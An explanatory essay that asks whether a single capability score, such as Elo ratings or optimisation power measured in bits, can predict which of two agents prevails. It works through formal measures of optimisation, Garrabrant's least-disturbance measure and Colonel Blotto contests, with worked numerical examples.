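# Does a single capability score predict which of two agents wins?

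## What would it mean for one score to predict the winner?

A capability score is a single number for how capable an agent is overall. Chess ratings and IQ are similar, but a chess rating covers only one game and IQ only one species. Theorists of agency have looked for more general measures. One candidate is optimisation power, which measures, in bits, how unlikely an outcome at least as good by the agent's own standards would have been if the agent had not acted. If such a score worked for all agents the way ratings work for chess players, anyone who knew two agents' scores could name the likely winner in advance, whatever they were competing over. Whether any score can do this depends on what "winning" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

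### Agents, tasks and preferences

An agent is a system that chooses actions so as to bring about outcomes it prefers. The usual picture comes from computer science: Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, draw an agent that receives percepts through sensors and acts on its surroundings through effectors. The picture is a roomy one. Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, count humans, robots and even thermostats as agents. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page from a group that works on the theory of agents, is stricter: a ball that rolls into a valley ends up somewhere predictable, but it is not trying to get there, and an agent is. (Whether a thermostat tries is partly a matter of taste, and little turns on it here.)

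An agent's environment is everything that turns its actions into outcomes, including any other agents. A chess player's environment includes the board, the rules, the clock and the opponent. A task is an environment together with a standard of success, which Russell and Norvig call a performance measure. A cleaning robot in the same house has one task if the standard is a clean floor and a different task if the standard is a low electricity bill.

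A competence profile lists an agent's skill level at each kind of task. A capability score replaces that list with one number.

Agents also differ in what they want, which can be described in two ways. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best without showing how much better one is than another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the differences between the numbers are also meaningful, although the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example that 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C, which stays true in Fahrenheit. Theorists get from a ranking to such numbers by looking at choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes apples best, then pears, then plums. If she values getting a pear for sure exactly as much as an even chance of an apple or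 a plum, the pear is halfway between the other two on her scale.

An ordering of states is of limited help in deciding which of two systems is more capable. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering alone can show whether a system is moving towards better states. Judging whether it does so more strongly than another system typically requires something more, such as probabilities or a utility function.

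### Three ways to prevail

Suppose two castaways, A and B, have each taken three tests alone, with marks out of ten.

| Task, done alone | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food | 9 | 4 |
| Building shelter | 3 | 5 |
| Navigating | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

"A prevails" could mean that A does better on every task. In the table that is false, because B builds the better shelter. It could also mean that A does better on average across the tasks, which is true, by 6 to 4. So a lead on average does not imply a lead on every task. Hernández-Orallo (2019) describes the same thing in tests of AI systems, where an agent can beat the best existing techniques on average across hundreds of tasks by specialising in some of them and improving on none of the rest.

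The implication does hold in the other direction, since an agent that leads on every task has the higher total and therefore the higher average. If A practises until its shelter mark rises from 3 to 6, it leads on all three tasks and averages 7 against 4. The same holds for a weighted average, provided that no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

The remaining meaning is that A wins a contest, a situation in which both agents act in the same environment and want incompatible outcomes. For example, the two castaways might share an island whose only spring yields enough water for one person. Even the improved A, who scores higher on every test, may go thirsty if B camps at the spring and drives others away. A may also win easily. We can't tell from their test scores, because each castaway earned them alone on an island and neither was tested on guarding anything. In a contest the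 opponent is part of the environment, so an action that was sensible alone, such as leaving camp for the day to look for food, can lose the spring.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) treats a rival agent as a kind of task, which works well for analysing existing results. But adding "beat B" to the list of tasks would not help the score forecast the contest with B, because scoring that task requires already knowing who won.

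People who evaluate artificial agents distinguish two settings, which *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) calls agent-versus-task and agent-versus-agent. In the first, each agent works alone and evaluators compare the scores afterwards. In the second, the agents meet directly, as in chess or the board game Diplomacy. Most general definitions of intelligence concern the first setting. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, adopt a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Measures in this tradition follow the idea that the more intelligent agent should collect more reward from environments "in some aggregate sense", as Alexander (2019) puts it in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. Collecting more reward overall doesn't guarantee that an agent will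 win when it competes with another for the same resource.

### What a number does to a ranking

A relation is transitive if it carries over along a chain. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, then Ann is taller than Cleo. "Beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. A total order is a transitive ranking that covers every pair, as "larger than" does for whole numbers. A partial order is also transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. If translators are ranked by the languages they know, someone who knows French and German ranks above someone who knows only French, but neither above nor below someone who knows only Spanish.

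Dominance is the partial order that matters most for agents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task in a stated set and better on at least one. After practice, A dominates B on the three island tests. Before practice, neither dominated the other, so the two were not comparable from their profiles alone.

If each agent has a numerical score, for any two agents either one score is larger or the scores are equal, and "larger than" is transitive. A ranking by score therefore places every pair and contains no loops, whether or not the actual results between the agents have those properties. (Strictly, this is a total order with ties, because two agents can have the same score.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the matching result for preferences: numbers can represent a ranking of outcomes only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

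When two agents are not comparable, the weights given to the tests determine which one scores higher. The table weights the three tests equally. If shelter carried more than two thirds of the weight, and food and navigation split the rest evenly, B would have the higher average from the same marks. When wins form a loop, no choice of weights can produce scores that predict every winner. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it is impossible to give rock a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock.

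In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander grants that true intelligence is probably not a total order, but replies that psychologists study IQ scores all the same. His own measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past infinity, because ordinary numbers impose more than an order. If scores are ordinary numbers, an endless series of agents, each at least one point ahead of the last, must eventually overtake any other agent. Alexander sees no reason to believe this of agents, since a master agent could go on designing better sub-agents forever while keeping each of them below itself. This is a good objection to ordinary numbers, but ordinals are also totally ordered, so using them doesn't solve the problem of unranked pairs. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, he instead asks how to compare two agents directly, without first giving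 each a number.

### A weak claim and a strong one

For a given set of agents and kind of contest, ignoring draws, the claim that a score predicts the winner has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the agent with the higher score has a probability of winning above one half. In the strong form, the size of the gap between the two scores also gives that probability.

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, is the best-known attempt at the strong form. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes the model in general terms: the probability of the result is an increasing function of the difference between the two ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give the usual formula, which one can rearrange as

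P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, a lead of 200 points gives about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

The weak form uses only the order of the scores, while the strong form also needs the distances between them to be right. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time. Under Elo's formula, ratings that fit both results predict that A beats C about 69 per cent of the time. If A in fact beats C 95 per cent of the time, the weak form still holds, but the strong form fails, at least in Elo's version. A single loop, in which C usually beats A, would make both forms fail.

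Either form must also specify which contests it covers. An Elo rating is calculated from results at one game, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that the system has no built-in way to represent which task the players faced. A score for overall capability is harder to produce, because the same number has to indicate the likely winner at chess, in a lawsuit and at the spring.

The score must also be set before the contest. If "more capable" just means "the one who won", the higher scorer always wins by definition. Elo ratings can easily include the result being predicted, because they change after each game. With a common setting of the update rule, a player given a 76 per cent chance by the formula gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. A fair test therefore uses the ratings from just before the match.

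More abstract scores must meet the same standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed counting optimisation in bits, describes an observer who uses some of the evidence about a mind to infer what it wants and some to infer how powerful it is. Together, the two conclusions must then explain the rest of the evidence, preferably by predicting it in advance, and must explain enough to outweigh the added complexity of assuming a mind is there.

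### Why people want such a number, and who doubts it

A single sound score is appealing partly because a forecaster needs only 100 numbers for 100 agents, rather than a separate win rate for each of their 4,950 pairs, some of which have never met. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* adds a reason that goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that repeated comparisons between pairs can reveal an underlying scale. Such a scale doesn't require a test with a top mark, so it can extend as stronger competitors arrive.

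A single score is also attractive because it would let us predict the winner without understanding how it will win. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move he can see, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is therefore a belief about outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* restates this for minds in general as the belief that a powerful mind will steer events towards the results it ranks higher. Yudkowsky's own formula for intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in the discussion below the essay he denied that intelligence in an arbitrary domain equals a raw count of bits.

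Discussions of AI's future often assume a single scale of capability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find this assumption in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They reject it, arguing that any weighting of goals and environments into one scale is arbitrary. Bostrom needs a scale when he writes of machines that reach parity with a human baseline and then pass it. But his definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, is closer to dominance and could work without a single scale.

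The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), cited his essay as an example of an unconvincing argument. Kelly's conclusion does not follow from his premise alone. If intelligence has several dimensions, some pairs of agents may not be comparable, but many still could be. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes roughly this position. It answers no, but says the gap between humans and chimpanzees is clear.

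## How is optimisation power measured, and can two agents' bits be compared?

Optimisation power rates an agent by the results it produces, so in principle one scale could cover a chess program, a castaway and a national economy. Calculating it requires the agent's preference ordering, a baseline distribution and the outcome that occurred.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky starts by ranking everything that could happen from the agent's point of view. He then takes the outcome that did happen and adds up its baseline probability and that of every other outcome the agent likes at least as much. The total is the chance that things would have gone this well without the agent. For an impressive result that chance is minute, so he converts it into bits:

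optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Here P is the probability under the baseline distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviewed several such measures in 2023, gives a simple case in which there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets its second favourite. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline chance is 1/4, and −log₂(1/4) is 2 bits. The agent's favourite would have scored 3 bits and its least favourite 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each further bit halves the baseline chance, so a one-in-a-million result is just under 20 bits.

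Bits from unrelated tasks add up because the measure is logarithmic. An agent that hits a one-in-four target in one task and a one-in-eight target in another has done something with a baseline chance of 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that repeating a task also adds bits. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight states scores 3 bits, and solving it again brings the total to 6, though the machine is no better at puzzles. Dovetail avoids this by reserving the phrase "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time.

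Because most actions have uncertain results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average number of bits over its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This also stops one unlucky run from making a good agent look weak.

### What the number depends on besides the agent

An agent's score in bits depends heavily on the baseline, which is how likely the outcome would be without the agent. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, a tidy room counts as 11 bits. In a house where somebody else would have tidied up half the time, the same work counts as 1 bit.

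"Without the robot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the robot is removed, switched off in the corner, or running its motors at random. A robot moving at random might knock over a lamp, making a tidy room less likely than if the robot were absent. One participant said that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. Another suggested a controlled experiment: set the room up the same way twice, once with the robot and once without. That would work well for a room, but not for a war, which can't be rerun.

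The number of bits also depends on the list of possible outcomes. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, and all are equally likely under the baseline, the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 for doing the same easy thing, only because there are more ways it could have done worse.

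The number of bits also depends on the agent's preferences. Another objection in the same discussion involves two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world in the agent's view and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first scores vastly more bits. This is a strong objection to counting all conceivable worlds as equally likely. It is weaker if the baseline is a random press, since the better button then scores 1 bit and the taco button scores 0, but the scores still differ even though the buttons are equally easy to press.

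An agent's preferences also cap its score, because it can't score more bits than it would get for achieving its favourite outcome. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. This AI can score only about 1 bit, 10 fewer than the tidying robot in the untidy house, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds structures around the sun to power a search for evidence that the coin might have survived.

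A target that scores more bits can be easier to find. Suppose an agent has to write a string of ten million binary digits in which no two neighbouring digits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings would play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file, so producing one of those scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the alternating problem, and composing a song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating problem only looks easy because a person sees the solution at once. It would be the harder of the two for something that could only try strings at random and learn whether each was right. He thought we should build our notion of an impressive solution out of the simpler notion of optimisation, rather than expect the two to match. That's a reasonable defence of the definition, but it's less reassuring if we want to use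 bits to tell which agent is more capable, because we mostly care about agents that don't search at random.

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong complained that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. A commenter replied that in such a case the world doesn't allow much improvement. Both points seem right, because rarity and value are separate quantities.

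### Wealth, power and resources

The economist Robin Hanson asked, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original essay, how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. A later commenter gave the example of a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then steer the world much further than Einstein can, without having become any cleverer.

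Yudkowsky denied that intelligence is a raw count of bits in reply to a question from Hanson, and he gave a longer answer in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008. Hanson had suggested thinking in terms of a production function, economists' term for the relation between a system's inputs and its output on a task. He had also said that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky agreed that the division was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but he guessed that the 80-bit mind was probably better designed. The arithmetic supports him, because blind guessing needs about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits and about a trillion trillion to reach 80.

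Yet the measure can't leave out resources either. Natural selection has produced remarkable animals, but it took 3.85 billion years, and Yudkowsky did not want a measure that made it look as intelligent as human engineers. He conceded that he was really ranking minds by their performance with the same resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering instead of a number. That would be a serious problem for a single score, because an agent that achieves more but uses more resources would rank neither above nor below one that achieves less and uses fewer.

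The same problem arises when testing AI systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two ways to compare them. One is to fix the spending and compare scores, and the other is to fix a target score and compare what each model spends to reach it. The second method gives a finite cost only for models that can reach the target. The two methods can disagree, because one agent may achieve modest results more cheaply while only its rival can achieve excellent ones.

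*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) focuses on efficiency, defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. This answers Hanson's question more directly than a count of bits does, because an agent gets no credit merely for having had plenty of resources. But the paper states that value in this sense exists only relative to a goal.

### When results are uncertain

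When chance is involved, a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine which of two agents is the better optimiser. Suppose both agents rank five outcomes in the same order, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first agent has a 70 per cent chance of producing outcome 4 and a 30 per cent chance of producing outcome 2. The second has a 60 per cent chance of producing outcome 5 and a 40 per cent chance of producing outcome 1.

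Which agent has done better depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, which the ordering doesn't show. The cautious agent has done better if outcome 1 is death and outcome 4 is nearly as good as outcome 5, but the gambler has if outcome 5 is far better than all the rest. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same odds to explain why an agent needs numerical values for outcomes, and not just an ordering, to choose between uncertain prospects. An observer comparing agents needs them for the same reason. The ordering is enough only when one agent is at least as likely as the other to reach each level or better, and there is no reason to expect that in an unpredictable environment.

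We could average the bits instead. With a baseline that makes all five outcomes equally likely, the gambler gets about 1.39 bits and the cautious agent about 1.02. But averaging treats bits as utilities, so it replaces the agent's ordering with a utility function that may not be the agent's own. It assumes that moving from outcome 4 to outcome 5 is worth a full bit and moving from 1 to 2 about a third of a bit, however much the agent wants to avoid dying.

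The results can be perverse. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 3 and 4 to three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline.

| What happens | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent secures the outcome worth 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| The agent creates an even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |
| The agent does nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |

Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as 3, so securing the 3 scores −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. The outcome worth 4 scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the outcome worth 0 scores none, so an even chance of the two averages 0.79 bits. The agent's own utilities rank securing the 3 first, doing nothing second and the gamble last, but expected bits reverse that order.

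Why not put utilities into the formula? *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries this by asking what share of the baseline's expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example above, the outcome worth 4 accounts for 4/7 of the total, which is about 0.81 bits. Now add an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of ever happening. The score for the same achievement changes to about 1.58. (The post itself claims that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes. Working through the fraction suggests instead that it drifts towards Yudkowsky's original figure. Either way, an impossible outcome shouldn't matter.)

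The post also examines a way of translating utilities into bits, which it credits to John Wentworth. In this translation, the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying the utility function by ten multiplies the bits by ten. The number of bits is therefore arbitrary, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

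A sequel later in 2023 wrote down what a good measure ought to do and asked whether anything could do it. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution over outcomes that the agent brings about, and u its utility function. The six formal conditions on the score are:

1. Continuity: the score varies continuously with p, q and u, without jumps.
2. Scale: multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
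3. Translation: adding a constant to u leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero: if p and q have the same expected utility, the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two distributions the agent might bring about, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent brings about one distribution with some probability and another otherwise, its score is the average of the two scores, with the same weights.

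An informal seventh requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scale, translation and convex-linearity. It fails the zero condition and strict monotonicity, as the table shows. It also fails continuity, because the score jumps when a slightly worse outcome becomes exactly as good as the one achieved.

Proposition 1 of the sequel identifies every measure that satisfies all six. The argument is short. Convex-linearity means that the score must be an average of some number attached to each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that this number must rank every gamble in the same order as the agent's utility function does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result that derives utilities from choices between gambles, two functions that agree on all gambles can differ only in their zero and unit. The zero condition then fixes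 the zero at the baseline's expected utility. What remains is

score = (expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / unit

where the unit may depend on p and u. If we take the gap between the best and worst outcomes as the unit, securing the 3 in the earlier example scores 0.17, doing nothing scores 0 and the gamble scores −0.08. The order is now right, but we have only recovered expected utility with a particular zero and unit. The proposition doesn't exclude the possibility that some clever choice of unit would be illuminating. Still, anybody who hoped for a theory of optimisation as novel as Claude Shannon's theory of information will find it discouraging.

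The conditions are open to dispute, especially strict monotonicity. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a stranger and get away with it, and the job pays more. The robbery may well be harder to pull off, but strict monotonicity requires the job to score higher. Whether to accept the condition depends on whether you think optimisation is about difficulty or about getting what you want. Neither view is obviously right for predicting who gets their way.

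### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity and keeping the rest. His measure is the least an agent would have had to disturb the baseline to do as well as it did. An agent that makes large changes to the world for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the small gain.

He measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

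D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / r(x))

The divergence is zero when p and r are the same. The score for an improvement is the smallest D(p‖r) over all distributions r whose expected utility is at least that of q. If the agent has made things worse, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would raise q's expected utility back to the baseline's.

In the running example, the smallest shift in probabilities that gives an expected utility of 3 takes the three outcomes from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The divergence is about 0.14 bits, which is the score for securing the 3. Doing nothing scores 0. The gamble scores about −0.02, because a small shift from a 50 per cent to a 58 per cent chance of the best outcome would raise its expected utility to that of doing nothing. The scores rank the three options in the agent's own order of preference.

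The drawback is that individual outcomes no longer have scores that can be averaged, so an observer needs an estimate of the whole distribution the agent brings about to calculate Garrabrant's number. The formula also gives an infinite score to any agent that makes its favourite outcome certain, if the baseline allowed any chance of something worse. The AI that vaporised the coin would therefore tie with an agent that had secured the best of a trillion possible worlds.

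### Later proposals

Some recent work ignores the agent's goal and measures what the agent could do. For a fully rational agent making one choice, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases individual power on the highest probability the agent could give each possible outcome. The simplest version adds up these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes at will has 3 bits of power, and an agent whose choices make no difference has none. This deals with the coin example, because an agent that could do almost anything scores high even if it wants very little. But the measure is a weaker guide to success, because an agent that can secure any of seven outcomes has about 2.8 bits even if it wants only an eighth, which it can't bring about.

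*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes, but it compares ranges without reducing them to a number. The basic comparison is by inclusion, so one position is more powerful than another if it offers everything the other offers and more. The paper then allows outcomes to be relabelled, so that a range can count as larger even when it contains different distributions. It finds that such a ranking can be extended only so far before agents with randomly chosen goals would no longer tend to seek more power.

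*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies how much better a given utility function predicts an agent's behaviour than random chance does, allowing for any level of competence at pursuing it. This helps to establish whether the agent has a goal, which Yudkowsky's measure assumes.

Other papers treat optimisation power as a parameter in a mathematical model. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), setting the parameter k to 0 leaves the initial distribution over world states unchanged, and increasing it shifts probability towards the states the agent values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter for "optimization pressure", starting from a uniform distribution over policies. Such parameters are useful for studying what happens as an agent grows stronger, but not for comparing two agents. Doubling every value of k would still give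 no change at zero and full concentration in the limit, so we learn little from knowing that two different optimisers both have k = 5.

### Which agents can bits compare?

The argument for using bits to compare agents with different goals is that bits, unlike utilities, have a natural unit. Yudkowsky wanted such comparisons, and argued in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that measuring how rare equally good solutions are helps to make them. If one agent hits a one-in-a-thousand target by its own standards and another hits a one-in-a-million target by its own, the two numbers are at least of the same kind.

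A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the best reason to doubt that two agents' bits can be compared. If one of two identical agents has an easy goal and the other an impossible one, a capability score should be the same for both, because only their goals differ. An achievement score should be higher for the agent that succeeded, so no single number can measure both capability and achievement. The reply granted that comparisons across utility functions can be unfair, but defended the search for a measure that works within one utility function.

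If we compare gains in expected utility instead, which agent scores higher depends on the unit. Suppose again that there are three equally likely outcomes. Agent A has utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and secures the outcome worth 3. Agent B cares about only one of the outcomes, and raises its chance from 33 to 55 per cent. If the unit is the gap between each agent's best and worst outcomes, B scores 0.22 and A scores 0.17. If the unit is the gap between the best outcome and the baseline's expected utility, so that a perfect result scores 1, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.33. Both units satisfy the six conditions here, and we can't tell from the agents' behaviour which to use.

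Two agents' bits can be meaningfully compared when the agents have the same goal, face the same baseline and produce definite outcomes. The agent with more bits has then achieved the outcome that both prefer, and the difference in bits measures how much rarer that outcome would have been without an agent. If the agents also have equal resources, this is a fair comparison of the agents themselves. However, Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

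Two castaways could meet these conditions if each wants a tidy camp on their own island, but not if each wants the only spring, because then an outcome near the top of one's ordering is near the bottom of the other's.

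## Does the agent with more optimisation power win in a shared environment?

Suppose two castaways, A and B, are adrift on a raft between two islands. A wants the raft to end up as far east as possible and B wants it as far west as possible, so they rank the outcomes in opposite order. Whether we can tell from their optimisation power who will get their way depends on whether we measure it before or after the raft stops.

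### Opposed agents' bits

Take as the baseline wherever the current would carry the raft if neither castaway paddled. When the raft stops at some position x, their realised scores are

a = −log₂ P(x or further east)

b = −log₂ P(x or further west)

These two ranges cover every possible position. Position is continuous, so the chance of stopping at exactly x is zero and the overlap doesn't matter. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1. A's probability is 2^(−a) and B's is 2^(−b), which gives

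2^(−a) + 2^(−b) = 1

If A gets 3 bits, A's probability is 1/8 and B's is 7/8, so B gets −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits. If A gets 10 bits, B gets about 0.001. Both get exactly 1 bit when the raft stops at the midpoint of the baseline distribution, and neither can score more than 1 unless the other scores less. (When outcomes come in lumps, the sum exceeds 1 by the baseline probability of the actual outcome, because both agents count it as at least as good as itself. If the only question is who gets the spring, at even odds, the winner scores 1 bit and the loser 0.)

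A therefore has more realised bits than B exactly when the raft ends up on A's side of the midpoint. The agent with more realised optimisation power did win, but only because "more realised optimisation power" and "won" both describe where the raft stopped. The bits don't measure who paddled harder, since A would still score well if a storm carried the raft east while both castaways slept.

We could try to credit each castaway's own effort by using a separate baseline in which only the other one paddles. Suppose each can move the raft 3 km and the current's drift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 km. Their efforts cancel out, and the raft ends where it started. Each scores 1 bit against the shared baseline. But without A, the raft would have had only about a 1 in 740 chance of ending there or further east, so A scores about 9.5 bits against its own baseline, and so does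 B. These scores describe how hard they worked more fairly, but they still depend on the final position, so they can't be a forecast.

### A contest that a score can predict

A forecast needs a score measured beforehand. Suppose each castaway has gone out alone, and that A typically moves the raft 5 km in an afternoon and B 4 km. If they then paddle against each other,

final position = A's strength − B's strength + drift

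where east is positive and A wins if the raft ends up east of its starting point. B can win only if the current carries the raft west by more than A's lead in strength. So

P(A wins) = F(A's strength − B's strength)

where F(d) is the chance that the westward drift is less than d. With the same normal drift as before, a lead of 1 km gives A an 84 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 km gives 98 per cent. One number per agent is enough here to name the favourite and also to give the odds. If the drift followed a logistic curve instead of a normal one, this would be the Elo formula in different units.

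Bits measured alone do almost as well. With drift as the baseline, moving the raft 5 km scores about 21.7 bits and moving it 4 km scores about 14.9, so the castaway with more bits is the favourite. But the gap in bits does not determine the odds. Two weaker paddlers who can move the raft 2 km and 1 km score 5.5 and 2.7 bits. Their gap is 2.8 bits and the stronger pair's is 6.8, yet in both pairs the better paddler wins 84 per cent of the time. In this contest, bits support the weak claim about prediction but not the strong one.

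The model works because it assumes a good deal:

- Only one variable matters, the raft's position.
- The pushes simply subtract, so neither castaway can block or exploit what the other does.
- Both start equally far from what they want.
- They choose how hard to push but not where.

Dropping any of these assumptions can easily break the prediction. If A wins only when the raft passes a line 2 km east of its starting point, A's chance of winning falls from 84 to 16 per cent. If B can throw A's paddle overboard, A's 5 km no longer helps it. The freedom to choose where to push needs a separate model.

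### Three fields

The standard model is the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. In their survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) trace the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 and its name to a 1950 memorandum by Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner for the US Air Force.

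Suppose there are three fields and whoever takes two of them wins. The examples below and the rule that follows them are simple arithmetic, not published results.

| Winner's forces | Loser's forces | Fields the winner takes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 (total 6) | 2, 2, 2 (total 6) | 1 and 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 (total 6) | 4, 1, 1 (total 6) | 2 and 3 |
| 4, 1, 1 (total 6) | 3, 3, 0 (total 6) | 1 and 3 |
| 3, 3, 0 (total 6) | 2, 2, 5 (total 9) | 1 and 2 |

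The armies in the top three rows have equal totals and beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so neither the total nor any other single score could predict all three results. In the bottom row, an army with a total of 6 beats one with a total of 9. The larger army wins field 3 by 5 to 0, but a win by 5 counts the same as a win by 1.

How much this matters depends on whether the agents can move their forces. If the three numbers are skill levels that an agent can't change before the contest, they are a competence profile, and the cycle is among agents. If the numbers are troops, a commander with 6 units could choose any of the three plans. Each plan loses to another with the same total, so an opponent who also has 6 units can beat a commander whose choice is predictable.

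A big enough lead does restore the prediction. Let n be an odd number of fields, and suppose that the stronger commander spreads a total of T evenly, with T/n on each. To win a majority, the rival must take (n+1)/2 fields, which costs at least (n+1)/2 × T/n. If the rival's total R is smaller than that, it can't even tie on a majority of the fields. Rearranging the inequality, the even spread is certain to win whenever

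T > 2n/(n+1) × R

With three fields, the stronger side needs more than 1.5 times its rival's total to guarantee a win, so any total above 9 is enough against 6. With five fields, it needs more than 1.67 times the rival's total. The multiple approaches 2 as the number of fields grows, so double the rival's force is always enough. With a single field, the multiple is 1, so the side with the larger total wins.

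At exactly 9 against 6, an even spread of 3, 3, 3 ties with 3, 3, 0 on two fields, and the result depends on the rule for ties. Below the threshold, if forces can be divided arbitrarily finely, no fixed plan is safe. The (n+1)/2 fields with the fewest forces hold at most their proportional share of the total, and a rival who knows the plan can send more forces to each of them. A commander with a modest advantage therefore has to keep the plan secret by choosing it partly at random.

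### What the larger force can expect

If both commanders randomise as well as possible, the totals become informative again. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the version in which each side tries to take as many fields as it can, with no special reward for a majority. As Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, restate his theorem, if there are n ≥ 3 equally valuable fields and the weaker side has more than 2/n of the stronger side's total, then

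weaker side's expected share of the fields = weaker total / (2 × stronger total)

The formula follows from how the two sides play. The stronger side's force on any one field is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its average per field. The weaker side doesn't have enough force to match that everywhere, so it leaves some fields empty at random, which Kovenock and Roberson call a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. On the fields it contests, it draws its force from the same range as the stronger side, so it wins half of them. A side with half its rival's force contests half the fields on average and wins a quarter.

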